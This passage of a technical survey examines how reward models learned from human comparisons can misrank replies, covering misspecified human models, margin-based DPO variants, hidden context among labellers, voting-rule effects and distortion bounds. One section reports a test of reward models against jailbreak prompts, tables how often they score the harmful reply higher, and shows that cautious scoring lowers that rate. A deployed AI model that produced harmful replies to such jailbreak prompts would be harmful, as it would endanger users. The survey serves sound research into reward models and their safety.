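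Comparisons within prompts also don't determine how scores for different prompts relate. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that the likelihood depends only on differences between replies to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to one prompt would therefore not change the fit. The data cannot rank a reply to a cooking prompt against a reply to a tax law prompt, so any order the reward model gives them comes from how the network generalises. This does not affect best-of-N sampling, which compares only replies to the same prompt.

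Sun and colleagues propose asking labellers to compare replies to different prompts. Two replies by the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, which makes the labels unreliable. Replies to different prompts tend to differ more in reward. Sun and colleagues prove that, under their assumption about labellers and some further conditions on ξ and on how rewards vary, random comparisons across prompts produce at least as many correct labels on average as comparisons within prompts.

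In their experiments, comparisons across prompts generally produced better reward models than comparisons within prompts. The researchers then had a reward model score ten replies to each prompt, so that they could choose pairs with different quality gaps. When they used the two middle-ranked replies, training on comparisons within prompts often failed to produce a useful reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped substantially. The advantage of comparing across prompts largely disappeared when they used the best and worst replies. Randomly chosen pairs had about the same average gap as the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that ordinary data collection could benefit from comparisons across prompts.

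Comparing replies across prompts would also connect items that are otherwise never compared, and the four-item example lacked such connections. But the evidence again comes from simulated labellers, which can compare any two replies because they assign a number to each. A person may find it unclear what it means for a recipe to be better than a piece of tax advice, and might judge the importance of the question instead. The simulated labeller's answers are also questionable. If it learned its scores from comparisons within prompts, as reward models usually do, its training data did not determine the differences in score between replies to different prompts.

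Pairing replies of very unequal quality to the same prompt is another way to get reliable labels, but it can weaken the links between items. Pukdee and colleagues varied how the losing replies were chosen in artificial data that followed the Bradley–Terry model. Connectivity, their measure of how well the comparisons link the items, fell when nearly all the losing replies were very bad, and also when nearly all were very good. Pairing only the best reply with the worst has a similar drawback, because the replies in the middle are never compared. The order among good replies matters for best-of-N sampling, which selects from them. To get that order right, a developer needs labellers to compare good replies with each other as well as with bad ones, even though labels comparing two good replies contain the most errors.

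## The view that small errors in the human model can ruin the result

If labellers compare every pair equally often, a wrong choice formula usually leaves the order intact. But other theoretical work shows that a nearly correct model of human behaviour can still lead to a badly wrong reward function. Most of these results concern demonstrations, in which a person performs a task and the learner infers the goal from their actions. They also rely on specially constructed cases. In experiments with more natural errors, the inferred reward improved steadily as the human model did. With comparisons, a small error can still reverse the order of two items if their scores are nearly equal or if few comparisons connect them.

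### Nearly the right model, the wrong reward

In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner starts with demonstrations, a record of situations and the action a person took in each, and looks for the reward function that makes those actions most probable. This requires a human model, a rule that gives the probability of each action under any reward function. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the total future reward the person can expect after taking it. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with βQ in place of r.

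In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how accurate the human model has to be. They measured the model's error by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the predicted ones, and the reward error by the squared distance between the true and inferred reward parameters.

Their negative result applies to any task with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. For any human model, any set of demonstrations and any positive error ε, however small, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by less than ε in every situation, but for whom the squared distance between the true reward and the inferred one is more than half the largest possible.

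The construction works because fitting uses only the actions that the demonstrator took. It starts with the assumed model and a true parameter θ* far from the one the learner would infer. It then changes how a person with parameter θ* behaves, by making their probability density very high in a tiny interval around each recorded action. The divergence between the assumed and changed models averages over all possible actions, so it stays small if the intervals are narrow enough. But every recorded action lies inside one of the intervals, so θ* fits the data best under the changed model. The learner still uses the assumed model, so it infers the same parameter as before.

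In an example from Hong and colleagues, the action and the reward parameter both lie between 0 and 1, and higher parameters reward higher actions. The only recorded action is 1, so the learner infers a parameter near 1. The demonstrator's real parameter is close to 0. However, they greatly overrate actions in a tiny region around 1, so they choose those actions with about a billion times the probability density that the model predicts.

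Such a demonstrator would hardly ever produce this data. The theorem requires each recorded action to be the demonstrator's most probable one, but a tall, narrow peak can contain very little probability. If the divergence in the example is 0.01, the demonstrator picks an action inside the peak only about once in 2,000 tries. Hong and colleagues regard their construction as adversarial and unlikely to occur in practice.

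### When a better human model guarantees a better reward

The same researchers prove a positive result under an extra condition called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards at a rate of at least c as the reward parameters change. The expected squared reward error is then at most 2/c times the average divergence between the person and the model.

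With unlimited data, the proof requires only the assumed model to meet the condition. Let D be the average divergence when that model uses the true parameters. The true parameters then have a loss exactly D above the lowest that any model could achieve, so the inferred parameters can lower the loss by at most D. The loss curves upwards around its minimum, which is at the inferred parameters, so if the true parameters are a distance d away, their loss is at least cd²/2 higher. Therefore cd²/2 ≤ D, and d² ≤ 2D/c.

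Roughly, the condition means that once raising a reward parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. This can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is the best action when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

They also derive bounds on the divergence for particular biases, including myopia, but these can be very loose. Suppose a person values a reward one step later at 0.97 of its immediate value, while the model uses 0.98. With five actions and a maximum reward of 3, the bound is 500, which is too large to be useful.

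The experiments were more informative than these bounds. In three small grid worlds, an agent could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, and 30% of its moves went in an unintended direction. The learner had to infer which of 64 values between 1 and 4 the goal had. The simulated demonstrators either underestimated the risk of unintended moves or cared too little about later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from 10,000 recorded actions by demonstrators who either misjudged the power of the engines or had not finished learning to play. In every case the reward error was small when the divergence was small, and it grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

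Hong and colleagues then collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who often crashed because they did not allow properly for gravity. They trained a program to imitate the pooled games and used it as the human demonstrator. The learner's human model was a mixture of this imitation and a near-optimal player. As the imitation's share rose, the reward error fell, and no small model error caused a large reward error. This is good evidence against the worst case, but the test was easy, because the learner had only one number to infer and its human model improved by moving directly towards the program that produced the data.

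### Which errors each human model tolerates

A small distance between parameters does not guarantee the right order. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore asked whether the learned reward function ranks policies correctly. A policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the right order is the ranking of policies by the demonstrator's own reward function. Their weaker standard requires only that the learned and true rewards have the same best policies, while the stronger one requires them to rank all policies in the same order. They assumed that data is unlimited and that the human model can exactly reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour under some reward function.

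They compared perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy, which assumes that people maximise their reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed human model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole order must match |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | Cannot recover the order even when the model is right |
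| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely and every action has some chance | Only a wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

If the learner assumes perfect optimality, any mistake can mislead it, because it infers that every action the person takes is one of the best. Boltzmann rationality allows for mistakes and requires only that the best actions be the most common, so it still fails if the person usually makes the same mistake. Skalse and Abate place maximum causal entropy between these two in its tolerance for mistakes.

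Under any of the three models, the inferred ranking can be wrong if the model has the wrong discount factor (the weight given to reward one step later) or is wrong about what actions do. In these results, any difference in the ranking counts as a failure, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the difference can be. Its distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies in the same order, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if the rankings are unrelated. A small distance also limits how much true reward a system can lose by optimising the learned function instead of the true one.

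The results were still negative. If behaviour changes continuously with the reward function, as it does under Boltzmann rationality, an arbitrarily small change in behaviour can make the inferred reward rank policies in almost the opposite order. One reason is that dividing a reward function by a million makes behaviour nearly random, so reversing the function's sign then barely changes behaviour but reverses the ranking of policies. Ruling out small rewards does not help, because a large reward can consist almost entirely of gains and losses that cancel out.

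A wrong discount factor causes trouble in a similar way. Suppose a reward function adds 990 points for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 on the next step for leaving it. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two cancel, so the person behaves as if neither existed. With a factor of 0.98, entering the room gives a net bonus of 10 points, which can change the best route. Scaling up both amounts can make this bonus arbitrarily large, so Skalse and Abate can prove that no error in the discount factor is small enough to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

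This does not contradict the experiments with myopic demonstrators, because the learner there could adjust only the value of the goal and could not add rewards that cancel out. However, Skalse and Abate object that the earlier analysis assumed a unique best-fitting reward function and left open whether log-concavity usually holds. They acknowledge that their own analysis covers the worst case, so a single problematic pair of reward functions rules out a guarantee even if the human model works for most other pairs.

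Experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) are consistent with both sides of this argument. The experiments showed that wrong human models can cause large reward errors, but that the errors shrink as the models improve, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Learning the human model from the same data as the reward is also difficult. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner that prefers simple explanations will always have degenerate solutions available.

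### From demonstrations to comparisons

The construction with narrow peaks does not work for comparisons, because a labeller has only two possible answers, and a large error in the predicted probability of either one would make the divergence large. If the divergence is below 0.01 for every pair, the real and predicted probabilities of each answer differ by at most about 7 percentage points.

The positive result carries over. Choose any scores that put the items in the true order, which here is the ranking by the labellers' own preferences. Let D be the average divergence between the labellers' answers and the Bradley–Terry predictions from those scores. By the same proof, the fitted gap between two items differs from the chosen gap by at most 2√(D/c), so the fitted scores order a pair correctly if its chosen gap is larger than this. For three items compared equally often, with no gap above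 2, c is about 0.105. If D is 0.01, the fitted scores correctly order all pairs with a chosen gap above 0.62, where the chosen scores predict that the better item wins at least 65% of the time.

The value of c depends on how well the comparisons connect the items, and if they connect them poorly, quite small errors can reverse the order. In the earlier four-item example, the fitted scores wrongly put B above A. Labellers compared only three pairs, and the real win rates are 60% for A over C, 60% for C over D and 90% for B over D. Equal scores for A and B would predict 68%, 68% and 82%. A model with A just above B would therefore be only about eight points out on each pair, with an average divergence of 0.018. If labellers compared all six pairs equally often, c would be 3.4 times as large for the same maximum gap.

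One of Skalse and Abate's lemmas applies to any data that depends on a reward function, including comparisons. For the order of items, it implies that the Bradley–Terry model still recovers the true order when labellers answer exactly as Bradley–Terry labellers would if the items had different scores in the same order. But the lemma applies only when the model can reproduce the labellers' answers, so it does not cover the labeller with a flat 10% error rate.

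The strict standard for demonstrations also requires more than putting single items in the right order. The earlier scores of 50, 3 and −8 for replies A, B and C match the order of their true rewards, which are 2, 1 and 0. A policy that always gives B has an average true reward of 1, and one that gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time has an average of 0.8. Their average learned scores are 3 and 15.2, so the learned scores rank the two policies the wrong way round. They still identify the best policy, which always gives A. The results on discount factors matter even less for single replies, because a labeller who judges a finished reply does not have to weigh earlier rewards against later ones.

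### A loss close to the minimum, with the wrong order

The problem of near-zero rewards has a closer counterpart in comparisons. If a reward model gives two items almost the same score, reversing them hardly changes the loss. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove a theorem to this effect for the usual training losses, including the log loss. The theorem concerns the reward class more than the human model, and it holds even if labellers never make a mistake.

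A useful guarantee would limit the ranking error, the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order, by some function Γ of the excess loss. The excess loss is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest in its class. As the excess loss fell towards zero, Γ would too. Theorem 4.3 shows that no such guarantee exists if the reward class meets three conditions:

- For any ε above zero, there is a pair of replies to which every function in the class gives scores less than ε apart.
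- For any pair, some function in the class gives the right order.
- The class contains the function that scores everything as zero.

The proof uses a dataset with a single pair, y and y′, chosen so that no function in the class separates them by more than ε. Labellers always prefer y′. Some function ranks the pair correctly, so the lowest possible ranking error is zero. The zero function produces a tie, which Mohri and Zhong count as a preference for y, so its ranking error is 100%. Its log loss is ln 2, or 0.693. With ε = 0.01, the lowest log loss in the class is 0.688. The zero function is therefore within 0.005 of the lowest loss but gets every comparison wrong, and a smaller ε brings it closer. Γ must then be at least 1 even when the excess loss is zero, so the bound does not restrict the error rate.

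The argument does not require a tie. A function that scores y slightly above y′ ranks the pair incorrectly, and its loss exceeds the minimum by no more than about 0.01. But the loss stays near 0.69, the value for a coin flip, so a developer could see that the model had learned almost nothing about this pair.

Mohri and Zhong argue that neural networks naturally meet the first condition. This is true only if something limits the size of their scores. If a network can multiply all its scores by any positive number, it can widen the gap in every correctly ranked pair without limit, and the condition fails. Their Theorem 5.5 restores the guarantee in this case, provided that the data is finite and the labels never contradict each other. Each misordered pair then adds at least 0.69 to the total loss, so a total below 0.69 means that no pair is misordered. Human labels do contradict each other,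 which keeps the total loss well above this level.

### The margin remedy

To fix this, they require a margin γ between the winner's score and the loser's. The log loss for a comparison becomes −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser) − γ), so scoring the winner only slightly higher no longer gives a low loss. They prove a new bound on the ranking error, but it includes an extra term for margins that the reward class cannot reach. For the pair in the theorem, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, this term is about 0.99. The new bound is therefore almost uninformative for the case that motivated it, although it can be useful for pairs the model can separate.

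A fixed margin would also force the model to separate replies that mean the same thing. Mohri and Zhong instead make the margin proportional to how much the replies differ in meaning, as measured, for example, by a separate language model. They applied this to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They compared the resulting method, SA-DPO, with ordinary DPO and with SimPO, a variant with a fixed margin. The table gives the share of test pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset that each method ranked correctly, averaged over five runs with an eight-billion-parameter model.

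| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies with clearly different meanings | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Replies with similar meanings | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| The most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

On a second dataset, with another model, SA-DPO improved on DPO by about two percentage points. An automated judge preferred SA-DPO's replies to DPO's 58.5% of the time. The improvements are modest except on the most ambiguous pairs, and the UltraFeedback labels come from an AI system rather than people.

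A test on 100 pairs of near-synonyms fits the theory less well. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. Mohri and Zhong attribute this to the relaxed margin, but ordinary DPO has no margin to relax, and subtracting a margin from a given score gap can only raise the loss. SA-DPO reached a lower loss because it pushed the scores of near-synonyms further apart, with a typical gap of 6.3 compared with DPO's 1.7. Both gaps are large, so the network could clearly give almost identical replies different scores.

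Ranking two replies in the wrong order does almost no harm if either would serve the user equally well. This is the best answer to the theorem, and SA-DPO relies on the same idea when it reduces the margin for similar replies. But similar wording does not always mean similar value. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, and a patient could be badly harmed if the reward model preferred the wrong one. A similarity measure that treats them as near-synonyms would set only a small margin for a pair whose order matters a great deal.

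## The view that people's answers contain no single true order

A third view questions the assumption, shared by the first two, that a true order exists. If labellers want different things, each can have a clear ranking while the group has none, and any single ranking then depends on the rule used to combine theirs. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to pooled answers applies one such rule, which ranks items by average win rate. This rule is defensible, but other well-established rules can put a different item first, and comparisons alone are not enough to determine which item would benefit people most.

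### Hidden context

Hidden context is anything that affects a labeller's answer but is not part of the reward model's input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term for several problems that researchers had usually studied separately. When a developer pools answers from many people, the labeller's identity is hidden context. The instructions are too, if the developer asked some labellers to pick the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. Lapses of attention also count, as do facts that the labeller knows but that are missing from the model's input. All of these look like noise in the training data, because the same pair of replies sometimes gets one answer and sometimes the other.

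In the formal set-up, the utility u(a, z) is how much the labeller values item a in context z. Each comparison comes with a random context, and the labeller picks the item with the higher utility in that context, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. The probability that A beats B is therefore the share of contexts in which u(A, z) is larger than u(B, z), plus half the share in which they are equal. The context can also include a random disturbance to each item's utility, so random mistakes need no separate term. If these disturbances are independent and normally distributed, the result is the Thurstone model.

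The reward model has to give each item one score for all contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that these scores rank items by average win rate when data is unlimited and all pairs are equally common. Their argument is much the same as the one for the earlier theorem on equal comparison.

Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, which a company trains on its customers' feedback. One question is whether the chatbot should mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of customers have high incomes, find the mention slightly annoying and lose 1 point of utility each, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. The mention raises average utility by 3.2 points, but 80% of customers prefer the answer without it, so the reward model learns to rank it lower.

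Some evidence suggests that reward models do worse where people can reasonably disagree. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many people out of ten would prefer each reply in 150 pairs. A popular reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer, but at only 0.57 when it had several. The sample was small, and the three people were guessing how others would answer.

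### A majority favourite in second place

Suppose that 55% of labellers rank three replies A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. Each labeller always answers comparisons according to their own ranking. The table shows how often the row reply beats the column reply.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 0.725 |
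| C | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.225 |

A majority prefers A to each of its rivals, but the model ranks B first. If all pairs are compared equally often, the fitted scores are about 0.99 for A, 1.52 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, although the actual rate is 45%.

These win rates are close to those used earlier to show that weak stochastic transitivity does not guarantee the majority order. Here they come from two groups of perfectly consistent people. Each labeller's answers satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but the pooled answers satisfy only the weak form. Everyone prefers B to C, so the strong form would require A to beat C every time, but A does so only 55% of the time.

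More data cannot show whether this is a mistake. A majority of labellers rank A first, but 45% rank it last, while all of them rank B first or second.

Even a routine step in preparing the data can change which item ranks first. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey research that applies voting theory to AI training. They note that many developers replace people's divided answers on a pair with the majority's answer before fitting the model. The model then ranks items by how many rivals they beat, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so the same labellers and formula now put A first.

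### Wins and average utility

A developer might instead want to rank replies by their average utility across labellers, known as expected utility. If people could report their utilities as numbers, ordinary least-squares regression would recover this order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons also recover it if hidden context disturbs every item's utility independently and in the same way, as simple slips of judgement might. Comparisons can produce a different order when the context matters more for some items than for others, as a student's income does for the Pell Grant.

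In such cases the answers may not contain enough information to find the order. Both sets of utilities below produce exactly the answers in the 55%/45% example.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: the 55% | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Case 1: the 45% | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Case 1: average | 0.550 | 0.945 | 0.405 |
| Case 2: the 55% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Case 2: the 45% | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Case 2: average | 0.955 | 0.505 | 0.428 |

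B has the highest average utility in case 1 and A has it in case 2, but no procedure that uses only the comparisons can tell the cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that any deterministic method of learning from such comparisons gets the order by average utility wrong for some population. In case 2, which also illustrates another of their results, the reward model puts B first even though every majority agrees with the order by average utility (A, B, C).

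The average win rate is an average over labellers, but each labeller contributes an item's percentile in their own ranking rather than its utility. A student who needs the grant badly therefore has no more influence than one who slightly prefers to read about it. According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, this neglects a minority with a great deal at stake, but giving extra weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

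Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that average reward cannot be learned from anonymous comparisons, but that a method can get closer to it if each comparison comes with a second one by the same labeller. If people split evenly over a pair of responses, they may all be indifferent, or they may belong to two equal camps with strong preferences. Asking each person two related questions helps distinguish these cases, because members of a camp give matching answers and indifferent people often don't. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per labeller can be enough to identify the whole mix of preferences, under certain conditions on its structure.

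### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, gives each item a range of possible scores instead of one. In the example, A could score 3 with probability 0.55 and 0 with probability 0.45, while B always scores 2 and C always scores 1. Random draws from these distributions reproduce all three win rates exactly, which no Bradley–Terry scores can do, and the wide spread for A shows that people disagree about it. However, the method does not reveal average utility. Changing A's high score from 3 to 10 fits the answers equally well, but raises A's average from 1.65, below B's 2, to 5.5.

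The researchers tried two versions. The categorical version learns the probability of each of several evenly spaced scores. The mean-and-variance version gives each item a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, so that

P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Both versions also give a summary figure, r², which is the share of all the variation in scores that comes from differences between items. The rest comes from hidden context.

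They tested the method on HH-RLHF, in which half of the comparisons record which reply was more helpful and half which was less harmful. The models were not given these labels. With the mean-and-variance version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 on the harmlessness data alone and 0.53 on the two combined. With the categorical version, the values were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture, but their values differ so much on the same data that r² is better for comparing datasets than for measuring hidden context in any one of them.

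The researchers then tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply. They paired each prompt with one safe and one harmful reply and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful one higher. The cautious variants in the table rate each reply by the 1st percentile of its score distribution rather than the average.

| Reward model | Training data | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
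|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance | Combined | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, cautious | Combined | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Combined | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Combined | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical model roughly halved the standard model's failure rate but was two percentage points less accurate. The improvement in failure rate came entirely from the caution, since both new models did worse than the standard one when they used average scores. Caution also combines preferences in a particular way, by giving most weight to the group or objective on which a reply scores lowest. That suits a choice between helpfulness and harm, but in a dispute over taste it would let a small minority veto a reply. The test covered only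 the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of chatbots trained on them.

### When everyone agrees on the scale

Even when people agree on what counts as good, their comparisons may not produce the expected order. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) compares three robot-control policies by the share of a task that each completes. The first two complete either the whole task or none of it, and succeed 30% and 70% of the time, respectively. The third always completes either 80% or 90% of the task, with equal probability. Their average scores are 0.30, 0.70 and 0.85. In every comparison, the run with the higher score wins.

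The second policy beats the steady one whenever it succeeds, which is 70% of the time. It also beats the first policy 70% of the time, counting ties as half a win, and the steady policy beats the first 70% of the time. The average win rates are therefore 0.30 for the first policy, 0.70 for the second and 0.50 for the steady one, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks the second policy above the steady one. In simulations, more data only increased the statistical confidence in this order.

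A better choice formula would not help, because the answers already satisfy strong stochastic transitivity and the second policy wins a clear majority against both rivals. A comparison records which side won but not by how much. The second policy beats the steady one by 0.1 or 0.2 and loses to it by 0.8 or 0.9. This is another case of hidden context, because the scores are assigned to policies while the answers depend on how a particular run turned out. Scoring individual runs would put the runs in the right order, but averaging those scores could still misrank the policies, as in the earlier example with scores of 50, 3 and −8.

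Badithela and colleagues conclude that researchers who can measure performance directly should average the measurements instead of converting them into wins. They also examined data from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people compare runs by real robots. With 1,200 runs of four policies, two of the four Bradley–Terry methods ranked a policy with average progress of 0.403 above one with 0.459. This ordering may have been due to chance, or the evaluators may have cared about something other than progress. Chatbot replies usually have no direct measure of performance.

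### Cycles

In the examples so far, one item always beat every other by a majority, but sometimes no item does. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters and three options, here called P, Q and R.

| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | P | P | Q | R | R |
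| Second choice | Q | R | R | P | Q |
| Third choice | R | Q | P | Q | P |

Twelve voters prefer P to Q, thirteen prefer Q to R, and fifteen prefer R to P, so the majorities form a cycle even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. Three established voting rules then pick three different winners. Ranking by average win rate gives R (0.54), Q (0.52), P (0.43). Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and recounts, gives P, Q, R. Ranked pairs, which here ignores the narrowest majority, gives Q, R, P.

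*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward function can represent any pattern of preferences except a cycle. It also describes many real-world preferences as cyclic, but supports this with the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent. The paradox doesn't show that such cycles are common.

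Measurements of how often preferences form cycles are scarce. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) presents 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers, but the cycle rates it reports, from 4.7% to 15.3%, are for language models acting as judges. A judge that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle 25% of the time. These cycles arose because single judges were inconsistent, whereas the cycle among the 23 voters arose because consistent voters disagreed with each other. There seems to be no comparable figure for human labels. Ordinary preference data could not provide one, because each reply usually appears in only one comparison and a cycle takes three. The nearest evidence is the earlier test on the Chatbot Arena votes, in which allowing for cycles did not improve predictions, but those votes rank whole chatbots rather than single replies.

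Researchers who think the cycles in people's preferences are real have proposed dropping single scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on a model that represents each reply by several numbers and computes a preference for each pair of replies. Swapping the two replies flips the sign of the preference. This model can represent a cycle, but the developer still has to decide which reply the system should give.

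One answer from game theory is the maximal lottery, which gives each option a probability of being chosen such that no option or mixture of options beats the lottery on average. For the 23 voters, it picks P with probability 3/11, Q with 7/11 and R with 1/11. Against P, for example, Q loses by 1 vote and R wins by 7, so the lottery's average margin is (7 × (−1) + 1 × 7)/11 = 0. R has the highest average win rate but the lowest probability of being chosen.

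Munos and colleagues trained their pairwise model for Nash learning from human feedback, a method that applies this idea to whole policies. It looks for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any other, typically by training a language model against versions of itself. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the approach to work by Wang and colleagues in 2023. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) presents it as a response to cases where no option beats all the others, since always giving the reply with the highest average win rate would hide the lack of consensus.

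However, when one reply beats every other by a majority, the lottery always picks it instead of sharing out replies in proportion to people's preferences. In the example of the 55% and the 45%, Nash learning would give everyone A every time, even though A is the last choice of almost half of them.

### How much the average user can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how badly these methods can serve the average user. They define distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the trained policy's average utility, so a distortion of 3 means the trained policy achieves a third of the best possible average. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utility function u, preferring x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))).

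Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that β is 5 and that a fifth of users value one reply at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining users value that reply at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The special reply then wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, like every other reply, although its average utility is 0.20 and theirs is 0.08. The curve σ flattens as the gap grows, so the minority's strong preference adds fewer wins than its size would justify. If each user answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

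(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)),

which is 2.5 when β is 5 and close to β/2 for larger values.

Nash learning achieves this limit. For RLHF, the guarantee is only the square of the same quantity, or 6.4 when β is 5, and for large β, RLHF's distortion is at least about β in some cases. These figures apply when training can change the model freely. In practice, developers limit how far the model can move from its starting point, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β.

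The proof uses three replies, X, Y and Z, and sets β to 10. Nearly all users value X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1, but two in every 10,000 value Y at 1 and both X and Z at 0. Because of this minority, Y wins 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons with Z, while X wins 2.2. If all but one in 20,000 of the replies in the data are Z, these rare wins determine the order of X and Y, and the reward model scores Y above X even though X's average utility is 500 times as high as Y's.

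This does no harm if the system can learn to give Z. But if the starting model almost never writes Z and training can change it only slightly, the choice is in practice between X and Y, and RLHF picks Y. Nash learning avoids this problem, and its guarantee holds for any mix of comparisons.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues responded to this result in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They attribute the exponential loss to the mismatch between the replies in the comparisons and the replies that the starting model writes. For a version of RLHF that clips extreme rewards, they prove that in a representative range of settings the distortion is of order β × B, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between any reply's frequencies in the two sources, so even a thousandfold difference makes B only about 7. If the two sources match, the distortion is of order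 β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. They conclude in their summary that RLHF does not usually break down merely because users differ.

The two papers are compatible, and Haghtalab is an author of both. Gölz and colleagues had pointed out that their construction relies on the mismatch and had left the matched case open. For developers, this means the source of the comparisons matters. A company that collects them on replies from the model it is about to train is close to the matched case, while one that reuses a public dataset of other models' replies may not be. All of these results are worst-case bounds and assume that each user follows the Bradley–Terry model. They do not measure how much utility real users lose.

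They also take average utility as the goal, which is a choice. Halpern and colleagues compare a reply worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities instead of adding them ranks the first higher. Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging on the grounds that a person's answers determine their rewards only up to an added constant. Only a weighted average ranks replies the same way whatever these unknown constants are, and equal weights are the natural choice.

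### The case for average win rate

The average win rate is arguably a fair compromise when one system has to serve everyone. It favours replies that most people find acceptable over replies that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. In the example, it picks B, which nobody ranks last. It also gives each labeller's ranking equal weight, so nobody has to compare how strongly different people feel. If everyone prefers one reply to another, the average win rate ranks the preferred reply higher, although a fitted model with a restricted reward class may not. Critics object that it can favour bland replies over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

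A more serious weakness is that the ranking depends on which other replies are in the comparisons. If labellers saw only A and B, A would win 55% of the comparisons. B overtakes A once C makes up more than 10% of the replies in the data, even though everyone prefers B to C. Shirali and colleagues list this dependence as a drawback of the method. A language model can easily cause this problem by writing the same answer in many slightly different wordings. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates. The developer must then choose how to measure similarity, and different measures can give different rankings.

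Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers can also exploit the rule. If the 55% who want A to win claim to prefer C to B, the average win rates become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and A comes first. A would still come first if just over 35% of all labellers lied in this way. Paid labellers who follow written instructions have little reason to do this, but people rating a product they use might.

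## How far real labellers depart from simulated ones

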